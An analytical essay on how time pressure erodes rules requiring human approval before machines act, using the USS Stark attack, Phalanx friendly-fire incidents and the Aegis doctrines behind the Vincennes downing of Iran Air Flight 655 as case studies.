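# Speed pressure and the erosion of human decision requirements: air defence, trading and the cases where the rule held

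## What a human decision rule requires, and how time runs out

A human decision requirement is a rule, an order or a design feature that keeps a machine from taking a kind of action until a person has decided on it. Armed forces have applied such requirements to firing weapons, nuclear powers to launches, and software companies to releasing new code. In stock trading the requirement was more of a custom, since no machine could place the orders. Machines can now make many of the decisions in all these fields, usually much faster than people. When acting sooner brings an advantage, or acting late is useless, the people in charge come under pressure to let the machine act without a human decision. The questions are whether that pressure predictably removes the human decision, and what has slowed its removal where people still decide.

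Any account of a human decision rule has to distinguish between the wording of the rule, how operators had set the system that day, and what the person at the console did. A rule can require approval for each shot while the system is set to automatic. The system can also be set to require approval while the operator approves every request.

### Where the person stands

Engineers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that particular action. A missile launcher, for example, stays locked until an officer approves a shot at a specific aircraft. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Adaptive cruise control works this way, braking when the car ahead slows unless the driver overrides it. With a human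 out of the loop, no one can intervene before the system's action takes effect. An airbag, for example, inflates before the driver can react.

The vocabulary goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, sorted control systems by whether they contained a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, thinks in *The End of the Loop* that the US military should drop it, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using cruise control is on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and distance, but in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the choice to turn cruise control on. James Baker, whom DiNapoli cites, defines the loop so broadly that a human is always in it, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. Specialists also disagree about narrower cases. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop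 the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, reserve "on the loop" for a user who controls only the planning and give the in-the-loop user the power to start or stop the automation, whereas the definitions above place someone who can only stop the automation on the loop.

The complaint is fair, but defining the loop around a single action answers it. A person is in the loop only if a particular shot, or order to buy, could not have gone ahead without their agreement. Baker's programmer is not in the loop by that test, because he agreed to the machine in general but not to any particular shot.

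DiNapoli's deeper reason for abandoning the term is that people also exercise control earlier, when they design, test and configure a system. He prefers "meaningful human control", which he defines as a person's ability to understand and shape a system's outcomes. His definition does not require the power to intervene at the last moment. Meaningful human control may well be the better standard for judging whether an army uses a weapon responsibly, but it is a poor test of whether people still decide each time, because a fully automatic gun with well-chosen settings could pass it.

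He argues more convincingly that having a person in the loop guarantees very little, since someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in a passage DiNapoli relies on, requires a trained, well-informed and accountable person with enough time to deliberate. Approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the time, information or training to refuse.

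Cowen and Williams distinguish two designs, "management by consent", where the machine waits for a yes, and "management by exception", where it proceeds unless someone says no. They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged and so counteracts automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Long quiet stretches, monotony and fatigue worsen this bias. But they exempt situations where almost no time is available, which is when commanders most want the machine to go ahead.

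### The time budget

A person can decide only if detection, judgment and action together fit inside the decision window, the time between detecting something and the last moment at which acting still helps. Naval engineers divide the work in much the same way. For Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, any air defence comes down to detecting, controlling and engaging, and against the most advanced missiles the critical factor is reaction time. (SSDS is the Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy began deploying in 1997 on ships without the larger Aegis system.)

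Take a ship under attack from a missile that flies a few metres above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. The range at which a radar can first detect it, in kilometres, is roughly

R ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres.

The constant 4.12 comes from geometry. A line of sight from height h touches the horizon at a distance of √(2rh), where r is the Earth's radius. The engineering website RF Essentials explains that engineers enlarge r by a third because the atmosphere bends a radar beam slightly downward. The reference sheet *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* gives the same rule in feet and nautical miles, with a constant of 1.23.

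With the radar 20 metres up and the missile at 5 metres, the two terms come to 18.4 and 9.2 km, so the missile appears at about 28 km. It arrives roughly 90 seconds later at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds later at 900 metres per second. If each approval takes 10 seconds, one person can handle nine of the slower missiles or three of the faster ones.

Those counts overstate the time available for a decision, because they include every second before impact, and the defending missile needs some of that time to reach its target at a safe distance. Suppose, for illustration, that it averages 900 metres per second and must meet the attacker at least 2 km from the ship. Its flight then takes about 2.2 seconds, so it must launch by the time the slow attacker is about 2.7 km away, or the fast one 4 km.

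| | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Time to last useful launch | 83 s | 26 s |
| Approvals before impact, 10 s each | 9 | 3 |
| Approvals before last useful launch, 10 s each | 8 | 2 |
| Approvals before last useful launch, 15 s each | 5 | 1 |

The 15 seconds in the bottom row comes from *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), which gives it as the typical time for a manual decision. All three were engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped to develop SSDS, the automatic system they were describing. In their harsher example, the effective horizon is about 10 nautical miles and the missile covers half a nautical mile per second, which leaves 20 seconds to impact. A 15-second decision leaves only five, with the interceptor still on the ship, and they concluded that a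 person could not be in the loop in this case. That conclusion depends on the 15-second figure, since a crew that needed only five seconds would have 15 left. Still, the margin is thin on any plausible figure. The naval training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* allows less than a minute between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. In a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a missile at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer while the defence takes 10 seconds to react.

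One shot per attacker is rarely enough. Prengaman and colleagues calculate that if each shot succeeds with probability p, M shots stop one missile with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, and the chance of stopping all N missiles in a raid is that figure raised to the power N. With p at 0.7 and two missiles incoming, one shot at each gives a 49% chance of stopping both, and three shots at each raise it to about 95%. They estimate that a ship typically needs three engagements per missile, so if every shot needs its own approval, the person in the example runs out of time before finishing with a single fast attacker.

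Two operators can handle twice as many targets as one if they can divide them and the ship has enough guidance channels, which many ships lacked. But a second operator does not shorten the first one's decision, so no amount of staffing can restore human approval once the window is shorter than the time one judgment takes. The curve of the Earth also limits the gain from better detection. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 metres adds about 4 km of range, which allows only one more 10-second approval before the last useful launch, against both the slow missile and the fast one.

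Engineers dealt with the shortage of time by moving the human judgment earlier. Officers enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement ahead of time, then monitor the system while it applies them. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne recommended such preset instructions over trying to react in real time. The officer who writes them has hours to think but no actual target to assess. Prengaman and colleagues acknowledged the risk that the system would fire at the wrong thing with little or no time for anyone to intervene. They therefore wanted a limit on how often false actions occurred at each step, with a stricter limit for launching a missile than for pointing a tracking radar.

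### Deadlines and races

The speed and geometry of an incoming missile's approach fix the last moment at which a decision is useful. Any decision made before then is in time, even if someone else could have decided faster. Trading firms competing for the same offer on an exchange have no such fixed deadline. The first order to arrive generally takes the offer, even if others were nearly as quick, so each firm has only as long to decide as its fastest rival takes to react. That time shrinks whenever the rival buys better equipment.

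The remedies depend on whether the time pressure comes from a deadline or a race. A navy facing a deadline can try to gain time by detecting the missile earlier or flying its interceptors faster, and the person at the console may get some of the extra seconds. In a race, a speed gain that everyone copies gives no one an advantage. But competitors could keep human decisions without losing ground to each other if they all agreed to slow down, an option a ship's captain doesn't have against a missile in flight.

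Over longer periods, the two kinds of pressure combine. Ousborne described a "reactive" threat, meaning that weapons developers study a defence and build their next missile around its weaknesses. He listed trends towards smaller radar signatures, lower flight, higher speed and coordinated arrival, nearly all of which reduce the defender's time. Coordinated arrival serves a saturation attack, which uses more weapons at once than the defender can handle one by one; in the worked example, at 10 seconds per approval, three fast missiles are enough. Competition between missile builders and ship defenders therefore sets the deadline over the years, although it is fixed during any one attack. Cowen and Williams, looking ahead to hypersonic weapons, expected the time available to approach zero. At five times the speed of sound, about 1,700 metres per second, a missile coming over the same 28 km horizon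 would leave the defender 16 seconds.

Officials who appeal to speed do not always make clear which pressure they mean. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the North American air defence command, told a Senate hearing in February 2020 that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to decide at "the speed of relevance". That phrase could equally refer to the deadline set by an incoming missile or to a wish to act before an adversary does.

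### How a requirement erodes

Erosion here means a fall in the share of decisions that people actually make, whether or not the written rule changes. It can happen openly, when the authority that wrote the rule repeals it or replaces a duty to approve each shot with a duty to supervise. Such a change leaves a document with a date on it.

An exemption leaves a rule in place but removes some cases from it. For example, standing orders might require approval for every shot except when missiles are inbound. On a ship whose interceptors exist to stop missiles, this seemingly narrow exception may cover nearly every shot the crew fires.

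A crew can switch a system's mode without changing the text of any rule. In Whitely's fictional story of a night attack, officers enter their engagement rules early in the evening, take the first targets in semi-automatic mode and make the last kills in full automatic. Aegis warships have comparable settings. Counting the hours spent in each mode would miss the effect of such a switch. If a crew runs its system in automatic for only ten minutes of a day, but all the firing happens in those ten minutes, then people made none of that day's firing decisions.

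Nominal approval is the hardest form to detect, because the log shows a person approving every time. Better evidence would be how many seconds passed between prompt and approval, how often anyone refused, and what the operator could have consulted before answering. A long run of approvals without a refusal proves little by itself, because the machine may have been right each time.

Sometimes there was no rule to erode. The requirements for SSDS called for an automatic mode from the start. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes US defence officials repeatedly assuring audiences that department policy guarantees a human in the loop, when it never has. DiNapoli agrees that the policy never mentions one. But the crew of a particular weapon may still have to keep a human in the loop, even though department policy does not require it. In 2021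 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. The department attributed this to the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire.

A system that was automatic from its first day can still take decisions away from people if they used to do the same job by hand. SSDS did this to some extent on the ships that received it. The airbag took no decisions away from people, because nobody had ever done its job.

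## USS Stark, 1987: the ship that did not fire

Phalanx is a naval gun that can find, track and fire on an incoming missile without anyone's approval. The US Navy had been putting it on warships since 1980. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of her crew. Stark had a Phalanx, but neither it nor any other weapon on board fired. The Navy's own findings only partly support treating the attack as a strong case for letting machines shoot without waiting for people.

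### Why navies wanted an automatic gun

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built Styx missiles, and Western navies had little that could stop such a weapon. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, they put much of their effort into electronic countermeasures and defensive missiles. Early defensive missiles were crude, so the US Navy also ordered a gun as a last resort. To get it quickly, the designers built it around an existing cannon, the six-barrelled 20 mm Vulcan. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, the Navy installed a prototype on USS King in 1973, and a prototype on another destroyer shot down every missile fired at the ship in tests.

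In May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine jet hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with an Exocet, a French missile that flies a few metres above the sea. Her crew had not fired at the missile. Twenty men died and the ship later sank. The loss made the threat from sea-skimming missiles hard to ignore, though Phalanx was already in service and so was not designed in response to the sinking. The Royal Navy hurriedly fitted Phalanx to the carrier Illustrious that summer.

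A Phalanx mount carries two radars. One searches around the ship, and a computer uses an object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat. The other then tracks both the target and the gun's own shells so that the computer can correct the aim until the shells hit. The versions of the time fired up to 3,000 rounds a minute but reached only about a mile, which an Exocet flying at 600 miles an hour crosses in six seconds. The gun can fire 300 rounds in that time, but a person who needs 15 seconds to decide, the figure the SSDS engineers used, is too late to contribute.

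Crews therefore make their decision about Phalanx beforehand, when they choose its mode. In standby the gun has power but does not engage. In manual mode it searches and tracks, and a person gives the order to fire. In automatic engagement mode it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it. The gun did not use IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer), so a friendly aircraft coming in low could look like a target. Three days after the attack, Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that this was why he normally kept the gun out of automatic (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times).

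### The evening of 17 May

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack shipping. According to an essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, they flew 330 such missions in the nine months before the attack on the Stark and hit 40 ships. Neither country had attacked an American warship, and Iraq was close to being an ally.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp ran the Navy's formal investigation and reported within a month. His findings, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, reconstruct the evening minute by minute.

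At about 20:15 Brindel visited the combat information centre, the room from which a crew runs its sensors and weapons. An American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi jet flying south, and Brindel told the officer in charge of the room, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. At 20:50 the petty officer who operated Phalanx went to the toilet without telling Moncrief. Five minutes later Brindel, now on the bridge, asked why Stark could not see the jet on her own radar. An operator switched the radar to its 80-mile setting and picked up the jet at about 70 miles. By then Brindel had gone to his cabin.

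At 21:02 a petty officer told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four nautical miles. At about the same time, according to the Naval Institute essay, the jet's radar locked on to Stark for several seconds. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, the petty officer asked permission to radio a standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." A minute later the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, came in to discuss administrative business and did not ask what was going on.

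The jet turned towards Stark at 21:05, at 32.5 nautical miles, and no one in the room noticed. At 21:07 it fired its first Exocet. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and at first took it for a vessel. Moncrief spotted the turn that minute. He sent for the captain, whom nobody could find, ordered radio warnings and told an ensign to take over the weapons control console. The executive officer was sitting at it and had to get up. At 21:08 the jet fired its second missile, Stark broadcast her first warning, and a sailor went up on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, radar-reflecting strips used as decoys.

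At 21:09 the lookout shouted that a missile was inbound. The warning reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information centre, but not Moncrief. A fire-control radar finally locked on to the jet, and the first Exocet struck. The second arrived 20 to 30 seconds later.

Those times are approximate. Sharp's team took some of the radio traffic from a recording made aboard another frigate and had to move parts of it forward by a minute to fit the other evidence. A joint US–Iraqi inquiry, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), put the attack about an hour later, probably because it used a different time zone. It also said that Stark's crew first noticed the jet's radar at 27 nautical miles, about four minutes after the Naval Institute's account places the lock-on, and judged that the radar was only searching.

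The joint inquiry put 70 seconds between the two launches but 25 between the impacts. Those figures are compatible because the jet was closer when it fired the second missile. Naval Gazing (2025) gives launch ranges of 22 and 15 nautical miles, and a missile flying at 600 miles an hour would cover the shorter distance about 48 seconds faster. The same blog identifies the attacker as a modified Falcon 50, a business jet, rather than the Mirage fighter in the Navy's findings.

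Brindel's first account is harder to reconcile with Sharp's. Brindel said he was in the command centre during the raid, that two to three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the lookout's sighting, and that Phalanx was going from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp found that Brindel was in his cabin until the first impact, that the warnings went out in roughly the last minute, and that Phalanx stayed in standby throughout. Sharp's version deserves more weight because he had formal hearings, logs and the radio recording to work from.

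### A slow decision, or none

An advocate of automatic defence could argue from Stark that missiles arrive too fast for people, who also hesitate because a mistaken shot may kill innocent people or start a war. On this view, if Phalanx had been in automatic, nobody would have had to decide in the last few seconds, and the 37 sailors might have lived. Brindel seemed to support the point about speed when he said that the crew had only a few seconds to act once the lookout had seen the missile.

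But the lookout's sighting came at the end of a much longer sequence. On the Navy's timings, and with 15 seconds for each decision, the crew had this much time:

| Event | Distance from Stark (nautical miles) | Time before first hit | 15-second decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty officer asks to warn the jet | 43 | about 6 min | 24 |
| Jet turns towards Stark | 32.5 | about 4 min | 16 |
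| First Exocet launched | 22.5 | about 2 min | 8 |
| First radio warning | 12 | about 1 min | 4 |
| Exocet comes within Phalanx's reach | under 1 | about 6 s | 0 |

An error of a minute either way would not change this conclusion much. The crew had enough time to decide until the last mile, and they could have set the gun for that last mile at any point in the previous hour.

The only hesitation in Sharp's findings is Moncrief's "No, wait", which was about a radio call. Moncrief and his watch assumed that the jet would fly past, and they were getting ready to record its details for a routine report. Sharp found that neither Moncrief, the executive officer nor the ensign at the weapons console ever gave an order to assign a weapon or engage. Because nobody raised the question of whether to shoot, the need for human approval cannot have delayed firing.

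Automatic mode might not have been enough. The missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the arc that Phalanx could cover. The Naval Institute essay concludes that the gun might have countered both if it had been in automatic and Stark had turned her side to the attacker, but she held the same course throughout. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a wrongly connected wire, and the crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, although the essay found no evidence that it was out of action. Automatic mode would therefore have improved the odds by some unknown amount, but an officer would still have had to take the threat seriously a few minutes earlier to give the gun a clear shot.

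The essay is more hopeful about chaff, which it argues might have worked even very late because the second missile caused the deaths and the crew had at least 20 seconds after the first hit. Sharp's findings weaken that argument, because the first Exocet, though it did not explode, carried burning fuel deeper into the ship and did more damage than the second.

The crew could not have fired quickly in any case. No one was working the weapons control console until after the jet had fired, and the petty officer who operated Phalanx was still away from his post. The machine guns were not loaded. Brindel, the captain, believed he had set a higher state of readiness than his watch officers thought was in force.

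Brindel later put the main blame on the equipment. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he conceded "deficiencies in the watch" but argued that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. His argument has some support where the missiles are concerned. The Naval Institute essay reports that in trials off Puerto Rico three days before the attack, which included one of Stark's sister ships, the Navy rated its defences against the latest Exocet only "adequate" and at times lost track of the incoming missile. Stark also had a receiver that should have detected the Exocets' radar signals and warned the crew. Neither of its operators saw a warning, and the man at the console had turned off the audible alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

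However, an operator tracked the aircraft on radar continuously from 21:01 until the first impact, so faulty equipment cannot explain why the crew did so little about it. The silenced alarm was one of two automatic aids against missiles that the crew had held back because both systems reacted too readily to harmless things.

The orders in force in the Gulf gave a captain the right and the responsibility to defend his ship against an imminent threat of attack, and they included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also called for warning any unidentified or potentially hostile aircraft that approached, and repeating the warning until the answer was satisfactory. Brindel read the orders more narrowly. He said that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly and that he could fire only if one showed hostile intent. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) thought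 he was right to keep Phalanx out of automatic under rules meant to avoid diplomatic incidents. The Naval Institute essay suggests that officers might hold back even with permission to act because commanders in the Gulf worried most about mines and political embarrassment, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been gravely embarrassing.

USS Coontz, a destroyer under the same command, had met an Iraqi Mirage three days earlier. According to the essay, her crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he came within 39 miles. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put an anti-aircraft missile on its launcher and armed the chaff. The encounter shows that a crew under those rules could prepare to fire in the time available, with people making every decision. It does not prove that Coontz would have survived an Exocet, because the jet never turned towards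 her.

This evidence suggests that Stark failed to defend itself more because no one aboard made a decision than because a decision came too slowly. Only the Iraqi pilot decided to fire that night. The joint inquiry found that he relied on his radar alone, in darkness, and mistook the ship for an Iranian one or one supporting Iran.

### Rules and guns after Stark

Sharp concluded that Stark could have defended herself without taking the first hit if her weapons had been used properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. His board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. The Navy instead reprimanded both men after they accepted responsibility. Moncrief resigned, and Brindel faced retirement at a lower rank. Other captains could see that failing to act, like firing by mistake, might end a career.

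Officials at first gave differing accounts of the rules of engagement. Within days of the attack, President Reagan announced that the order for American warships was now "defend yourselves", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the force in the Gulf, said that the rules had not changed and that his ships were not there to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately. The Navy had modified the rules by the time Sharp reported in June. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, also in the Gulf, shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, which showed that firing early was not a safe choice.

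Evidence of how crews set Phalanx in later years comes largely from incidents in which something went wrong. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait with the frigate USS Jarrett, a sister ship of Stark, two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic engagement mode, fired a burst at it. About four rounds struck Missouri, and one went through a bulkhead. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* reports no casualties and describes the firing as a malfunction. It places the incident during a real attack, in which Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

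The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* gives a different sequence. The Silkworm came before dawn, and Missouri's crew switched her own four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but none of them fired. Jarrett's gun hit Missouri that afternoon in a false alarm, after another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. This account is more detailed, and it explains that Jarrett held fire in the morning because the Silkworm was out of her gun's range. In both accounts, Jarrett's gun was in automatic and no person chose the target. Four years after the attack on Stark, the crew of a ship of the same class had the gun in the setting that Brindel had avoided, and it fired on another American ship's decoys instead of a missile.

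Five years later a Phalanx destroyed a friendly aircraft. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6E attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to fire at. Yugiri's gun, firing 50 rounds a second, hit the jet instead, and both airmen ejected and survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (1996) reported the next day that officials suspected a mechanical fault. Japan's naval chief later attributed the accident to human error by Yugiri's crew, according to Aviation Week's *FRIENDLY-FIRE PROBE CONTINUES*. The accident is therefore weak evidence against automatic mode, though it confirms that Phalanx would readily shoot down a low-flying friendly aircraft once it had locked on. Brindel had feared a combination of the two accidents, in which an automatic gun fired at a harmless aircraft.

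The US Army later mounted Phalanx on land to defend against rockets and mortar rounds. At sea, crews have rarely needed it. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called this the first reported case of a Navy ship using the weapon against a Houthi threat. By then American ships and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles in that campaign with other weapons. Those weapons reach much farther than a mile, so they usually leave a person more than six seconds to decide.

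## Aegis warships: automatic firing modes, Flight 655 and USS Gettysburg

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, fires missiles that reach tens of miles. Like Phalanx, it can be set to fire without human approval. The Navy has preferred to let people decide, and its crews have twice fired on the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter jet and narrowly missed a second.

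### Built for saturation attacks

During the Cold War the Soviet Union armed bombers, submarines and ships with anti-ship missiles, and American admirals expected them to launch dozens at once at an aircraft carrier. The carrier's escorts would have coped badly with such a saturation attack, because their rotating radars updated each target's position only once every few seconds and each interceptor usually occupied one of the ship's few guidance radars from launch to impact.

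Aegis, which entered service in 1983, removed much of that limit. Its main radar, SPY-1, has fixed panels that steer their beams electronically, so it can search the sky and follow many targets at once. Its interceptor, the Standard Missile 2 (SM-2), flies most of the way on autopilot with corrections from the ship and needs a guidance radar to light up the target only at the end.

A rough calculation shows that, after this change, human approval limited a ship's rate of fire much more than before. Suppose a ship has four guidance radars and each interceptor flies for 40 seconds. If every interceptor needs guidance for the whole flight, the ship can handle six a minute. If each needs it for only the last 10 seconds, the ship can handle 24. An officer who takes 15 seconds over each decision approves four a minute, which is close to the first rate but far below the second.

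### From manual identification to Auto-Special

Aegis crews use "doctrine" to mean an instruction that they store in the ship's computers and switch on when they want it. It specifies conditions and what the computer should do when a target meets them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) ranks the options by how much they leave to the machine.

With no doctrine active, sailors identify every track (the computer's running record of one radar contact) by hand. They consider the object's position and speed, whether it answers IFF and what electronic signals it gives off, then label it friend, unknown or hostile.

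Three doctrines automate parts of this work, and a crew can activate any combination of them. IFF doctrine sends the identification query to contacts inside a set geographic area. Identification doctrine assigns the label, using location, speed, course and the IFF reply. Drop-Track doctrine deletes tracks that match preset criteria for false contacts, such as weather. All three affect the decision to fire, though none of them fires a missile. An officer who approves a shot at a "hostile" track may be relying on a label that no person chose, and if the computer wrongly deletes a contact, the crew cannot make any decision about it.

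Auto SM doctrine is more automated. The computer alerts the crew to targets it classes as threatening, but the crew must launch the missiles themselves, so the human is still in the loop. Under Auto-Special doctrine, the computer fires at any target that meets the set parameters unless someone stops it, so the human is only on the loop.

Sailors at the consoles activate these doctrines, and the captain is responsible for the result. The Navy does not publish the parameters for Auto-Special, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly crews set them. A crew could limit the mode to objects flying just above the waves at missile speed, or include anything that approaches without answering a radio call, and the risks would be very different. The Navy also does not appear to have published how often its ships have switched on Auto-Special or how many missiles they have fired in that mode.

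Indirect evidence suggests that crews use automatic firing sparingly. Kahn and colleagues find that the Navy's staffing, training and written guidance favour human decisions, unlike the Army's handling of its similar Patriot system. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised sending friendly aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Sailors were therefore learning to doubt their equipment, but also to resolve that doubt in favour of shooting when they were in a hurry.

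### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on Vincennes, with review comments from General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against the ship's tapes, which recorded what Aegis had detected and which buttons the operators had pressed.

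After the attack on Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains need not wait for an opponent to shoot first. Vincennes had received warnings that Iran might attempt something over the weekend of 4 July, and Iran had just moved some F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and the military. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Vincennes opened fire on the boats at 06:43 Greenwich time and was still fighting them when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on its scheduled service to Dubai.

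The ship's radar detected the airliner at about 06:47, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Over the next three minutes the crew began sending radio warnings, first on a military distress frequency and then on the international one. At about 06:50 several people in the combat information centre heard a report of an F-14. An identification operator had also briefly picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

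At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship's crew told their commanders that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. The commanders agreed but told them to warn it first. At 20 miles the aircraft was giving off no radar signals that would suggest an attack, and the captain, Will Rogers, held fire and ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at it. He decided to fire in the last half-minute before 06:54 and turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet.

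Crist calculated that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and Crist put Rogers's real decision window at less than one minute. The window closed when it did because Iranian fighters carried Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and Rogers needed enough distance to fire again if he missed. Crowe thought Rogers had to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, and it was covering five or six miles every minute.

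Aegis would normally have given Rogers far longer to decide. If its radar had found the same aircraft 150 miles out, he would have had about 25 minutes before it came within 10 miles. But he was fighting close to the airfield, so there was no aircraft to detect until it took off. Crowe wrote that geography had eroded the system's advantages and that the machine could not lengthen the captain's decision time.

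### What the tapes recorded and what the captain heard

Aegis tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The information that reached Rogers was wrong on several points.

| | What the ship's tapes and other evidence established | What people told the captain |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, a type of reply that civil aircraft use | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew linked to F-14s |
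| Altitude | Climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit | Falling, in reports from about 11 miles out |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, a few miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |
| Type of aircraft | Airbus A300 | F-14 |

The false IFF reading probably came from another aircraft. The operator had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the aiming point stayed there as the airliner flew away unless someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and Fogarty's team thought that a military aircraft at or near the airfield might have answered. The ship's main radar system never registered that code.

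The altitude reports are harder to explain. A petty officer kept announcing over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the small display at his console would have shown it climbing. The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who attributed the reports to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure what is happening discard or distort information that does not fit. The petty officer was sure he was watching an attack, and others reported that he was yelling by the end.

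Two people could have corrected him. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him to advise on aircraft, and that officer could have seen the true altitude on the console in front of him. He passed on the report without looking, and later explained that he had no reason to doubt the men who made it. The officer who took over his old job had qualified only through on-the-job training, and Crist concluded that the change had left the ship without a second check. Rogers was watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

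Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next few miles. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have kept its original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

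If Crowe is right, the most important judgment about Flight 655 was made before it took off. Under standing guidance in the Gulf, ships were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner's crew then had to prove they were harmless by answering radio calls on a frequency they were apparently not monitoring. Crist ordered a correction to that guidance, which suggests that he too thought it dangerous. The written rule still left the decision to fire to the captain, but the guidance had already set what he should assume if he ran out of time.

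Aegis had an accurate altitude for Flight 655 and an IFF reply consistent with an airliner, but Crowe noted that an attacker could send the same reply as a disguise. He stressed that nobody had claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to do so. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system could do when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this.

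That limits what anyone can conclude about automation from Vincennes. Although the sensors were right and the people wrong, whether Auto-Special would have spared the airliner depends on its parameters. Narrow parameters, written for low and fast missiles, would have excluded an airliner climbing through 13,000 feet at about 380 knots. But the guidance for the Gulf presumed that anything from Iran that closed on the ship and ignored warnings was hostile. With parameters that followed that guidance, the computer would probably have fired too, and perhaps earlier, since Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark when he had permission to shoot, and a preset rule to fire at 20 miles would not have waited.

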